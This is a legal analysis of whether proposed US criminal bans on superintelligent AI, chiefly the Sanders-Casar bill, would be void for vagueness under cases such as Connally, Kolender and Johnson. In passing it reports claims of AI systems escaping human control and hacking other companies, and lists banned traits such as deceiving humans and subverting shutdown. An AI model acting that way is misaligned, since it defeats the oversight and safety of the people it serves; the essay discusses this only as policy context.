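# Void-for-Vagueness Risk in Criminal Bans on Superintelligent AI

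## The vagueness rule and the bills that would make superintelligence a crime

Void for vagueness is a rule of American constitutional law that invalidates a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement by giving police, prosecutors or juries no standard to follow. Over the past century the Supreme Court has applied the rule to laws on wages, vagrancy, street gangs and loitering. The rule could also apply to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed in September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to build superintelligence, which is roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most or all domains, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

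Congress has not passed the Sanders-Casar bill, and no court has ruled on a ban of its kind. Predictions about how such a law would fare rest on older cases about other subjects, and those cases often depended on a single word. The Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey statute in 1939 over the word "gangster" and a Cincinnati ordinance in 1971 over the word "annoying." The bill's wording therefore needs a close reading, and it changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction.

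### The text of the Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026. That day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers. Sanders and Casar had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary released with the announcement, gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance in "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

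The sponsors introduced the bill itself on September 23; the Senate version is S. 5493. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its definition covers a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report based on an advance copy, gives the same two alternatives and likewise uses "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed".

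Dropping "match" raises the threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that would surpass even artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical kind that equals human reasoning. A ban on systems that match humans would have covered general intelligence too. But the introduced definition still requires the same measurement, because deciding whether a system exceeds human performance requires knowing the level of that performance and whose performance it is.

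"Most" also replaced "a broad range". The new word looks firmer because it means more than half, which can only be determined from a total. Psychologists and engineers have no agreed list of the domains of human thought, let alone of its tasks, which can be divided as finely as one likes. Someone who splits mathematics into forty tasks and counts child care as one will get a different majority from someone who does the reverse.

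The alternative about destruction or disempowerment avoids the comparison with human beings, but nobody can test for it directly. A developer or prosecutor would have to infer that a system was capable of either one from partial evidence, such as success at hacking or weapons design in a controlled trial. The September 3 summary had extended disempowerment to include "undermining" the US government, which could cover anything from a coup to a disinformation campaign. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti reports that language in the definition as introduced.

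The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Stan and Cappelletti both describe the introduced definition without a modification clause, but news reports compress statutory language, so the omission is only weak evidence that the sponsors removed it. What a model can do varies with elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that a tester uses to bring out its best performance. With the clause in force, a developer would have to judge both the model it has built and every version that someone else could easily make from it. The word "easily" does not specify how much work is allowed. An expert's afternoon would presumably qualify and a year's work by a large team presumably would not, but most real cases of further training fall in between.

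#### Precursor characteristics

A separate prohibition covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that the bill treats as warning signs of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen in Reason opposing the bill, quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. According to Roll Call, the list also includes the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The September 3 press release had already named subverting shutdown commands as an ability the sponsors meant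 to ban.

These traits are more concrete than "most domains or tasks", and a developer could at least design a test for some of them. How much the list helps depends on its legal relation to the general phrase before it. If the six items are the whole definition, a court can interpret each one separately. If they are only examples, "could lead to" extends the definition beyond them. That phrase is very loose because it sets no probability or time limit, and skill at arithmetic could lead to superintelligence in some chain of events. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a catch-all phrase that followed a list of examples, so a challenger would argue hard that the six items are only examples.

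Even a listed trait can be ambiguous. A poker program that bluffs literally deceives humans, but few people would call that a warning sign of superintelligence, and a court would look in the rest of the text for a reason to exclude it.

#### The forbidden acts and the mental state

A system needs only one precursor trait to fall under the ban. According to Reason, the ban prohibits developing, possessing or funding such a system, as well as deploying it, whether inside a company or to outsiders. The bans on possession and funding could expose people well beyond the large laboratories to prosecution, including investors. A graduate student who has downloaded an openly published model could also fall within the ban's wording later, when someone else discovers how to elicit a listed ability from the same model.

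The introduced text, unlike the September 3 summary, includes a mental state requirement (mens rea or scienter), which concerns what the defendant knew or intended. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover both intentional and reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness ordinarily means that a person was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. A developer could therefore commit the crime without intending to build a banned system or being sure that it had built one, if it saw a serious chance that training would produce one and went ahead.

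The sponsors' summary set a maximum sentence of 20 years for individuals, which the sponsors likened to existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. Entities would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Under the summary, these penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, even if the attempt failed. Cappelletti says the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases".

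#### The pause and the number 10^25

In addition to the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI systems. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines these as systems that took 10^25 or more floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. To train a model, a developer adjusts its internal numbers against large amounts of data until it performs well. The arithmetic this takes is called compute, so this definition sets a compute threshold, a legal line at a number of operations. The bill's definition of superintelligence is a capability definition, which identifies a system by what it can do. People usually apply such a definition using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures a model's abilities, but neither Stan nor Cappelletti reports any benchmark in the bill's definition.

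A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before starting it, although which operations count is open to dispute. But it cannot check in advance whether the resulting system will exceed human beings in most domains. A single bill uses both standards, and the difference between them matters a great deal for a rule about fair notice.

The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

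Cappelletti reported that Sanders and Casar's bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January, it would have to be reintroduced in the next one, and reintroduced bills often have new wording. In an interview that Reason cites, Casar has already mentioned a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, which he thought might attract Republican votes. The 2026 bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a bill built around that idea would have to supply its own definition.

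### How other bills draw the line

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had defined superintelligence a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938). Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a digest of the bill, lists the definition's elements: the system can work for long periods without human direction, its cognition can "match or exceed" that of people in "most" domains, and it may be able to modify itself to get around human control. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition combines "match or exceed" with "most", the September 2026 summary combines "match or exceed" with "a broad range", and the introduced Sanders-Casar text combines "exceed" with "most". A defense lawyer would offer a judge these three different boundaries, drafted in about a year, as evidence that "superintelligence" has no settled meaning.

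Much less depends on the definition of superintelligence in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, however. The bill would create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI and watch for superintelligence. A company that refused to take part would face daily fines, but nobody would go to prison because a model had exceeded human cognition. Officials who were unsure whether a system fit the definition could study it further, whereas a defendant who guessed wrong under the Sanders-Casar bill would face a prison sentence. The bills also define deployment differently. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938, as published on Congress.wiki), a developer deploys a system by letting it out of its custody, through sale, release or some other form of access. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers deployment inside the company.

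*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on September 8 that lawmakers in the United Kingdom also have a bill that seeks to ban superintelligent AI. If the bill passed, British courts could not strike it down for vagueness, because they cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They could at most declare it incompatible with Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to define crimes clearly, and the act would remain in force until Parliament changed it.

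American states have also considered making it a crime to train certain AI systems. As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1493, a bill for the 2026 session, would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI to do certain things, including forming an emotional relationship with a user. Class A felonies carry a minimum sentence of 15 years. The phrase "emotional relationship" is itself imprecise, but the bill ties the offense to what the developer is trying to produce, and a company training a companion chatbot knows it is doing so. A ban on superintelligence concerns companies training larger general models, which may have only a rough idea of what their models will be able to do.

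### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same restriction on the states. Courts would apply the same vagueness test to a federal or a state ban on superintelligence. Neither amendment mentions vagueness. Judges derived the rule from due process, partly to offset the old and rather harsh principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. If the government may punish people for breaking a statute they never read, the statute must be one they could have understood.

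The vagueness rule also rests on the separation of powers, under which legislatures define crimes and courts apply the definitions. In *United States v. Reese* (1876), the Supreme Court warned against legislatures setting "a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leaving judges to decide afterwards whom to let go.

#### Fair notice: Connally

The classic statement about notice comes from *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages "in the locality" of the work. Paying less was a crime punishable by fines or jail, and each day of underpayment was a separate offense. A company that built bridges for the state sued to stop the labor commissioner from enforcing the law.

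The Supreme Court sided with the company. Justice George Sutherland wrote that a law violates due process when people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and disagree about how it applies. Oklahoma's statute failed because two of its terms were too vague. Men in the same trade earned different wages depending on their skill and employer, so "current rate" described a range, and the contractor had to guess which wage within it the state required. "Locality" could mean the town, the county or some larger district around the bridge, and the rate would vary with the area chosen.

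A ban on systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains has much the same problem. Like "current rate", "human cognitive performance" covers a range, which includes children, average adults, trained professionals and the best people in the world. "Domains" has no fixed boundaries either. A company trying to comply would have to choose which humans to compare its system with and which domains to count, and it could learn only at trial whether the jury agreed with its choices.

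Sutherland recognized in *Connally* that courts had upheld statutes whose words had a technical or special meaning well enough known to the people they governed, or a settled meaning in the common law, even if those words involved some question of degree. A law for chemists, for example, may use the vocabulary of chemistry. The government would therefore argue that machine-learning engineers, the people most likely to face prosecution, know what superintelligence is. Engineers use the word constantly, but they may not agree on where superintelligence begins, and *Connally* requires a meaning definite enough for them to apply it correctly.

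#### Arbitrary enforcement: Kolender

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court treated guidance for the people who enforce a law as more important than notice to the people who must obey it. California made it a crime for anyone loitering or wandering on the streets to refuse to identify himself and account for his presence when a police officer asked. The state's courts had read this to require "credible and reliable" identification. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under the law about fifteen times in about two years. Prosecutors charged him twice and convicted him once, and he sued.

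Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion struck the law down on its face, meaning as written and for everyone. The statute set no standard for what a suspect had to do to comply. A pedestrian complied when the officer who stopped him was satisfied, and another officer might not be satisfied with the same answer. O'Connor wrote that a criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand and must not encourage "arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". She treated the second requirement as more important and wrote that the legislature must give the police at least minimal guidelines.

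A capability definition could leave a federal prosecutor, like the patrolman, to decide what the law covers. Suppose that testers run a new model on 100 tasks, and it beats trained specialists on 40 of them and ordinary adults on 85. A prosecutor who takes "human" to mean a specialist would not bring charges, because the model does not beat humans on "most" tasks. A prosecutor in another district who takes it to mean an ordinary adult would seek an indictment. Both readings are consistent with the statute. The few possible defendants would all be prominent companies with political friends and enemies, which gives a judge another reason to worry about who gets charged.

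The comparison has limits. In Lawson's case, one officer decided on the sidewalk, and nobody reviewed the decision until later. A case against an AI company would pass through a grand jury, supervisors at the Justice Department and a trial with expert witnesses. Those steps slow a prosecutor down and expose the decision to prosecute to criticism, but they do not supply the missing standard, which under O'Connor's opinion must come from the legislature.

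#### How strict the test is: Hoffman Estates

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. The usual authority on how much clarity to require is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A suburb of Chicago required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop whose goods included pipes and roach clips, challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, finding the ordinance clear enough for at least some of the shop's goods. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion also set out the factors that determine how strictly a court should apply the vagueness test.

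Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in laws with criminal ones. The Hoffman Estates ordinance was nominally civil, with fines of $10 to $500, but Marshall described it as quasi-criminal because of its prohibitory and stigmatizing effect, and allowed that this might call for a relatively strict test. The Sanders-Casar bill's 20-year maximum sentence is far more severe, so a court would probably begin its review with a strict test.

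However, Marshall wrote that economic regulation faces a less strict test, because its subject is usually narrower and businesses, which have to plan carefully anyway, can be expected to read the relevant law before they act. This description fits a company with a legal department and a very large sum to spend on a training run especially well, so the government's best argument for the less strict test would start there. The argument would be weaker for an investor or a graduate student, whom the words "fund" and "possess" also cover.

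Marshall added that a business may be able to clarify a doubtful rule by asking the authorities or using an administrative process. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could eventually provide that clarification, since it would review plans before development began. But the pause would take effect before the department had its staff, and until then developers would have no specialized agency to ask.

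A mental state requirement can also save a vague law, especially from the objection that it gives too little notice. Someone who knows he is doing what the law forbids can hardly complain that he had no warning. A recklessness requirement gives less protection than a knowledge requirement. Either one helps only if the law defines what it forbids, because a person cannot consciously risk crossing a line that nobody can locate.

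Marshall called the threat to constitutionally protected rights perhaps the most important factor, because people who fear an unclear law will keep quiet about things they have a right to say. Courts have not settled whether training a model, or possessing the numbers that make up a trained one, counts as expression under the First Amendment. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, and AI companies would surely rely on that ruling. If a court agreed with them, it would require still more precision from Congress.

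These considerations point to a demanding review, mainly because of the prison term. The large laboratories' commercial sophistication favors a more lenient review, but Marshall's remarks about business concerned an ordinance whose maximum penalty was a $500 fine, and a judge would hesitate to rely on them when a long prison sentence is at stake. A ban could still survive demanding review. Courts uphold most criminal statutes against vagueness challenges, including many that use words like "reasonable" or "substantial", and the Supreme Court wrote in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

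### Vagueness and breadth

The vagueness rule concerns how clearly a law defines a crime, not how much it forbids, though people often call a law vague when they mean that it forbids too much. A statute that made it a crime to train any neural network would outlaw spam filters and much of modern medical imaging. A defendant could attack it on other grounds, but he could not say that he had no idea what it prohibited. Even a narrow law that makes modest demands can be vague. Oklahoma's wage law applied only to contractors on public works and required only that they pay the going rate, yet the Court struck it down for vagueness.

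The First Amendment doctrine of overbreadth, which is separate from vagueness, applies when a law reaches a substantial amount of protected speech along with conduct the government may punish. In *Hoffman Estates*, Marshall rejected the overbreadth challenge before turning to vagueness as a separate question. When a clear law covers too much but doesn't affect speech, fixing it is mostly up to voters and legislators.

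A very broad law can give prosecutors a lot of choice and still satisfy *Kolender*. If everyone on a road drives five miles over the speed limit, the police choose whom to stop, but the limit is a number and each driver knows he is above it. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), prosecutors were free to choose between two overlapping firearms statutes with different maximum sentences. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge because each statute clearly described the conduct and the penalty. The rule in *Kolender* concerns laws that don't clearly define the offense for officials, and it doesn't guarantee that prosecutors will charge every offender.

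Reason's criticism of the Sanders-Casar bill raises both vagueness and breadth as problems with the first precursor trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The evaluation group METR had estimated that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Schlangen writes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly". He adds that "automate" has no such qualifier and, by the sponsors' own description, already covers the AI that leading laboratories are building today.

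But "automate" is less clear than he allows. Programs that check code for errors have automated one step of AI research for decades. A system that chose the questions, ran the experiments and built its own successor would automate the whole process. The clause is clear but very broad if it covers the automation of any step. It is much narrower if it covers only the whole process, and a company could then argue that people still do some of the work. A developer has to decide which meaning Congress intended before it can tell how much the clause forbids.

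## Johnson v. United States and definitions based on human-level ability

A definition that compares a machine with humans leaves open which level of human performance counts and how far the machine must surpass it. The main modern precedent on a law with two such gaps is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The case concerned a prison sentence for firearm possession, so its reasoning needs some adaptation to apply to AI systems.

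### The residual clause

Federal law forbids convicted felons to possess firearms, and at the time of *Johnson* the usual maximum sentence was ten years. The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for a felon with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offense. Congress defined violent felonies partly by naming burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives. It also included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Lawyers call these words the residual clause.

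Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. One of his earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun in Minnesota. The trial judge counted it as a violent felony under the residual clause and sentenced him to 15 years. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether possessing such a shotgun qualified. After hearing argument, the justices asked for a second argument on whether the clause was too vague to enforce. Six of them held that it was, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia.

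Under an earlier precedent, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a defendant's past crime and estimate how dangerous it was, rather than consider what he had actually done. Scalia objected that the clause gave judges no reliable way to decide what the ordinary case was. In *James v. United States* (2007), a case about attempted burglary, the majority imagined an officer or a homeowner confronting the burglar, and violence following. Scalia, in dissent, imagined someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Both scenarios are plausible, and a judge who preferred one could not prove the other wrong.

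After settling on a picture of the crime, a judge still had to decide how much risk was "serious". The four named crimes were supposed to set the level, but the risk each one poses varies too much to do so. A burglar might enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist might threaten his victim in person or mail a letter about an embarrassing secret. Scalia compared the clause to a list of "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue" and any other color that involves shades of red, where the examples make an otherwise clear phrase confusing.

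The U.S. Supreme Court also counted its own record against the clause. In four earlier cases the justices had kept changing the test:

- In *James*, they compared the crime with its closest relative on the list. This worked for attempted burglary, because burglary is on the list, but most crimes have no such relative.
- In *Begay* (2008), they asked whether the crime was typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive", and decided that drunk driving was not.
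- In *Chambers* (2009), they relied on a statistical report about people who fail to report to prison. No comparable report exists for tens of thousands of other crimes.
- In *Sykes* (2011), they used common sense, with statistics as support, on an Indiana law against fleeing the police. That law covered high-speed chases and also drivers who merely failed to stop at once.

Lower courts also struggled to apply the clause. Scalia was troubled that they disagreed about what they were supposed to examine. He did not mind that they reached different results, since even clear laws produce close cases. He wrote that each uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they left judges guessing.

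The government replied that some crimes are clearly dangerous. Scalia agreed but held that a few clear cases do not save a vague law. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have violated it. By the same reasoning, the government could not defend a superintelligence ban against a vagueness challenge just by describing a machine that outperforms every human at everything.

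### Dimaya, Davis and Beckles

*Johnson* did not settle how many of the residual clause's faults another law would need to share to be void for vagueness. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government was trying to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". The statute defined that term partly as a felony that "by its nature" carries a substantial risk that the offender will use force. Unlike the residual clause, this definition had no confusing list of examples, and the justices had not spent years trying and failing to apply it. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck it down by five votes to four. The official summary of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion lists two features the clauses shared, "an ordinary-case requirement and an ill-defined risk threshold". Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, objected that *Johnson* had rested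 on the "sum" of the residual clause's features, many of which the definition in *Dimaya* lacked.

Under *Dimaya*, a challenger does not have to show years of judicial confusion if the law requires someone to measure an imagined thing against an unstated threshold.

*United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned two men convicted after a string of gas station robberies. A federal law lengthened sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence" and defined the term in nearly the same words as in *Dimaya*. To save the law, the government asked the justices to drop the ordinary case and let a jury decide whether the defendant's own conduct had been dangerous. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for another five-to-four majority, accepted that a jury could judge real conduct without a vagueness problem. But according to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Davis, 139 S. Ct. 2319 (2019)*, a case summary for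 law students, the majority held that the statute's text and structure did not allow that reading. *Davis* somewhat helps defenders of a superintelligence ban, because legislators can base a ban on the actual system from the start.

The Court had set a limit on these rulings in *Beckles v. United States* (2017). The federal sentencing guidelines contained a clause worded just like the one in *Johnson*, but Thomas wrote for the Court that defendants cannot challenge the guidelines for vagueness, because they only advise judges and do not fix the range of sentences a judge may impose. A superintelligence ban would define a crime, so *Beckles* would not protect it from a vagueness challenge. If the Sentencing Commission later advised longer sentences for crimes involving especially capable systems, *Beckles* would probably protect that advice, however loosely worded.

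### The dissents and Thomas's doubts

Justice Samuel Alito, the lone dissenter in *Johnson*, thought his colleagues were simply tired of residual clause cases. He argued that a law is void for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications. In his view, judges who disagree about a law's meaning should keep working on it, as they do with the Constitution. He also thought the clause could be read to apply to the defendant's actual conduct, and that courts must adopt a reasonable reading that saves a statute. Scores of other laws use similar terms for risk, and the government had listed examples in a 99-page appendix.

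One of Alito's points would count against a ban on superintelligence. He wrote that fair notice matters less for sentencing rules, since they apply only to someone already guilty of a crime. Johnson knew he could not lawfully have a gun, and the clause affected only how long he stayed in prison. The definition in a superintelligence ban, however, would determine whether a developer had committed a crime at all.

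Thomas agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand, but only because he thought merely possessing a shotgun was too remote from any injury to be a violent felony. He doubted that the U.S. Supreme Court should void laws for vagueness at all. Early American judges had dealt with unclear criminal laws by reading them narrowly, a practice now called the rule of lenity. Thomas took an example from Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, of an English statute that prescribed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle". The courts found the last three words too loose for a capital crime and applied the statute only to sheep. By Thomas's account, the Supreme Court first struck down a law for vagueness under the due process clauses in 1914. For years afterward it used the doctrine mostly against economic regulations, which it was also striking down under other readings of due process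 that judges have since abandoned.

Thomas's approach would still give a developer some protection, because a judge could refuse to convict the maker of a borderline system and leave the ban in force for clear cases. But other developers would have to wait for their own trials to learn whether the ban covered their systems. Gorsuch, often Thomas's ally on historical questions, disagreed with him in *Dimaya*. He argued in a separate opinion that the founders would have recognized the rule against vague laws, and that it keeps legislators from handing their job to prosecutors and judges. Since two justices who both start from the Constitution's original meaning disagree about whether the doctrine belongs in it, it is hard to predict how future justices would react.

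### Which humans, which domains

The law at issue in *Johnson* required judges to imagine the ordinary case of a crime. A capability definition would similarly require someone to imagine a human to compare the system with. When Sanders spoke to Cappelletti about a system that becomes "smarter than human beings", he did not specify which humans he meant. He could have meant the median adult, the trained expert or the best person alive, and each would put the legal line in a different place.

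A small invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose there are only three domains (chemistry, law and programming) and only three people, one specialist in each.

| | Chemistry | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 95 | 40 | 40 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Programmer | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| AI system | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The median score in every subject is 40, so the system beats the median person in all three. It also beats each individual in two of the three subjects, which is "most" of them, but it loses to the best person in every subject. Everyone in the courtroom could therefore agree on all twelve scores and still disagree about the verdict, because the developer is guilty if the law means the median human or any single human, and innocent if it means the best human in each field.

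The example resembles actual systems in one respect, which is that a general model does not have to specialize as people do. A model could outdo each living person in most subjects and still be worse than the specialists in every subject. It is far from obvious that Congress would want to call such a model superintelligent.

The definition also leaves open which domains count, just as it leaves open which humans are the comparison. People build tests mainly for skills that are easy to score, such as coding and mathematics, so a majority of the domains with good tests may cover only a small part of human mental work. Someone would also have to decide whether domains count equally. If medicine and crossword puzzles have the same weight, a system could become illegal by improving at crosswords. "Most" then creates a problem similar to the one "serious" created in the residual clause. But unlike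 "serious," which never had a definite meaning, "most" has one once somebody supplies the list, and this difference favors the ban.

Jurors would apply the ban under a judge's instructions, whereas judges applied the residual clause themselves. A judge who told jurors to compare the system with the best human experts would make a choice that Congress had avoided and that could decide the case. If the judge left the choice to the jurors, they might agree on guilt but base their verdict on different domains of ability.

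Unlike the residual clause, a new ban would have no history of failed interpretation, which would help the government early on. In *James* and again in *Sykes*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that the clause was vague, and it changed its mind only after courts had struggled to apply the clause for more years. The first developers to challenge a superintelligence ban could likewise lose if the court wanted to see first how judges applied it. But a court does not have to wait. In *Connally*, the Court struck down a wage law before the state had tried to enforce it against the company.

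### The defense: a real system in front of a jury

The government's best reply comes from *Johnson* itself. Dozens of criminal laws punish people for creating a "substantial", "grave" or "unreasonable" risk, and Scalia wrote that he did not generally doubt their constitutionality. These laws require a jury to apply a loose standard to something that actually happened. He quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that a man's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

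On this view, the law in *Johnson* failed because judges had to apply it to an imagined crime, and its loose wording alone would have survived. Soon after the decision, Rory Little asked on SCOTUSblog whether the real problem was the "categorical" approach, which made judges ignore the facts. A prosecution under a superintelligence ban would concern an actual system that testers could run. Experts for each side could explain the results, and jurors would have to find beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. How well this argument answers a vagueness challenge depends on which part of the definition the prosecutor uses.

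#### "Exceeds human cognitive performance"

The defense is strongest here because the system and its test results are real. But the definition compares the system with an abstract human, and choosing which human to imagine is a lot like choosing the ordinary burglary in *Johnson*.

A prosecutor would answer that jurors in negligence cases already ask what an imaginary "reasonable person" would have done, and nobody thinks this makes negligence law void. But jurors know that standard of care from living among other people. They have no similar shared sense of how well humans do at organic chemistry, or of whether the right comparison is a chemist. A better analogy for the prosecutor might be a law against driving faster than is safe, where experts can testify about braking distances, although in that case the experts and jurors know they are trying to establish whether the speed was safe.

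In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld a law against offering or seeking child pornography. Scalia wrote for the Court that difficulty in proving a fact does not make a law vague, but "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is" does. A superintelligence trial could involve this indeterminacy even with very good tests.

A developer could be tried over a system that outscores professional physicists on a timed set of research problems, ties with professional forecasters at predicting world events, and does worse than experienced analysts at office research. The system beats ordinary adults at all three tasks.

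A juror who took "human" to mean a specialist would find that the system beat humans in one domain, tied them in another and lost to them in the third. It would not exceed humans in most of the three domains, so he would acquit. Another juror might compare the system with ordinary adults and convict. A third might ask whether the system had exceeded the physicists at all, since they could have solved the same problems with more time. His answer would depend on whether "performance" includes speed.

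The wording also matters for the tie among forecasters, which would have counted against the developer under the September 3 summary's "match or exceed" but not under "exceeds".

More testing would not settle the disagreement between these jurors, because they accept every result and disagree about what the statute means. Scalia described this problem in *Williams*. A court would probably find this part of the definition too vague if Congress did not state which level of human ability to use for comparison, though this prediction is fairly uncertain. The contrary view is also reasonable, because a future system might beat the best specialists at nearly everything, and a judge in that case could think the choice of comparison makes little practical difference.

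#### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes similar wording from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. But the order set an interim compute threshold, and it used the definition to decide which companies had to report to the government, not who could be imprisoned.

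Jurors would have to judge a version of the system that might not exist. They would first have to imagine the person modifying it, who could be a hobbyist with one graphics card or an engineer with a rented data center. Scalia asked similar questions about the ordinary burglar and the ordinary extortionist, and found no answers in the statute.

A prosecutor could avoid much of this by hiring an expert to make the modification and showing the jury what the modified system did, so that the evidence concerned a real system. The expert's success would show that the change was possible, and the record of his hours and costs would help a jury decide whether it was easy. His success would be weaker evidence of what the developer could have known earlier, particularly if he used a method discovered after the model's release. If nobody had made the modification, the prosecutor would be asking for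 a conviction based on a hypothetical system, and the defense of the statute drawn from *Johnson* would mostly fail.

#### "Plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity

Nobody can run a decisive test of whether a system has the power to destroy or disempower humanity. In *Johnson*, Scalia noted that the judge had to picture the burglar and also imagine what happened afterward. Jurors in a disempowerment case would have to do the same on a much larger scale, imagining the system's plan and how governments, armies, and the people who run the data centers would respond. One juror might imagine officials cutting the power within an hour, while another might imagine a system that had copied itself abroad long before anyone noticed.

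The government could argue that juries already decide whether a device "could have" exploded. But a bomb's chemistry is well understood, and an expert can build a copy and set it off. AI experts have no comparable theory of how a conflict between a machine and humanity would go. The Institute for Law & AI paper makes the related point that, for regulation in general, capabilities are much harder to measure than computing power, and risks are harder still.

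The phrase also has no stated threshold. "Sufficient capabilities" could mean that the system would probably succeed, or that it would have one chance in a thousand. A legislator worried about extinction might well want to ban a system with the smaller chance, so a court could not assume that Congress meant "probably". The definition would then combine an imagined event with an unstated level of risk, the two features that together made the statute in *Dimaya* unconstitutionally vague.

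The parallel isn't exact, because judges in *Dimaya* had to imagine a typical member of a whole class of crimes, whereas these jurors would assess one particular system. If testers had caught that system copying itself to outside servers and seizing money, the jurors would have concrete evidence to discuss. But they would still be predicting a catastrophe from partial evidence, without knowing how likely the catastrophe had to be. Of the three phrases, this one seems most vulnerable to a challenge based on *Johnson*.

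### Should a ban name the outcome it is meant to prevent?

Some supporters of a ban have reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In 2025 a corporate lawyer published *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The lawyer criticizes proposals that define the forbidden artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that such a rule cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The post recommends banning specific precursors instead, as arms control agreements do with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, it suggests measurable abilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people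 systematically.

The post's argument about timing is too strong. A law against systems that *could* cause extinction can apply before anyone dies, just as laws against reckless driving apply before a crash. The Sanders-Casar bill bans the capability, so prosecutors would not have to wait for disempowerment to occur. But they would lack a way to tell which systems have that capability. The post's comparison with plutonium is more persuasive on this point, because an inspector can weigh plutonium.

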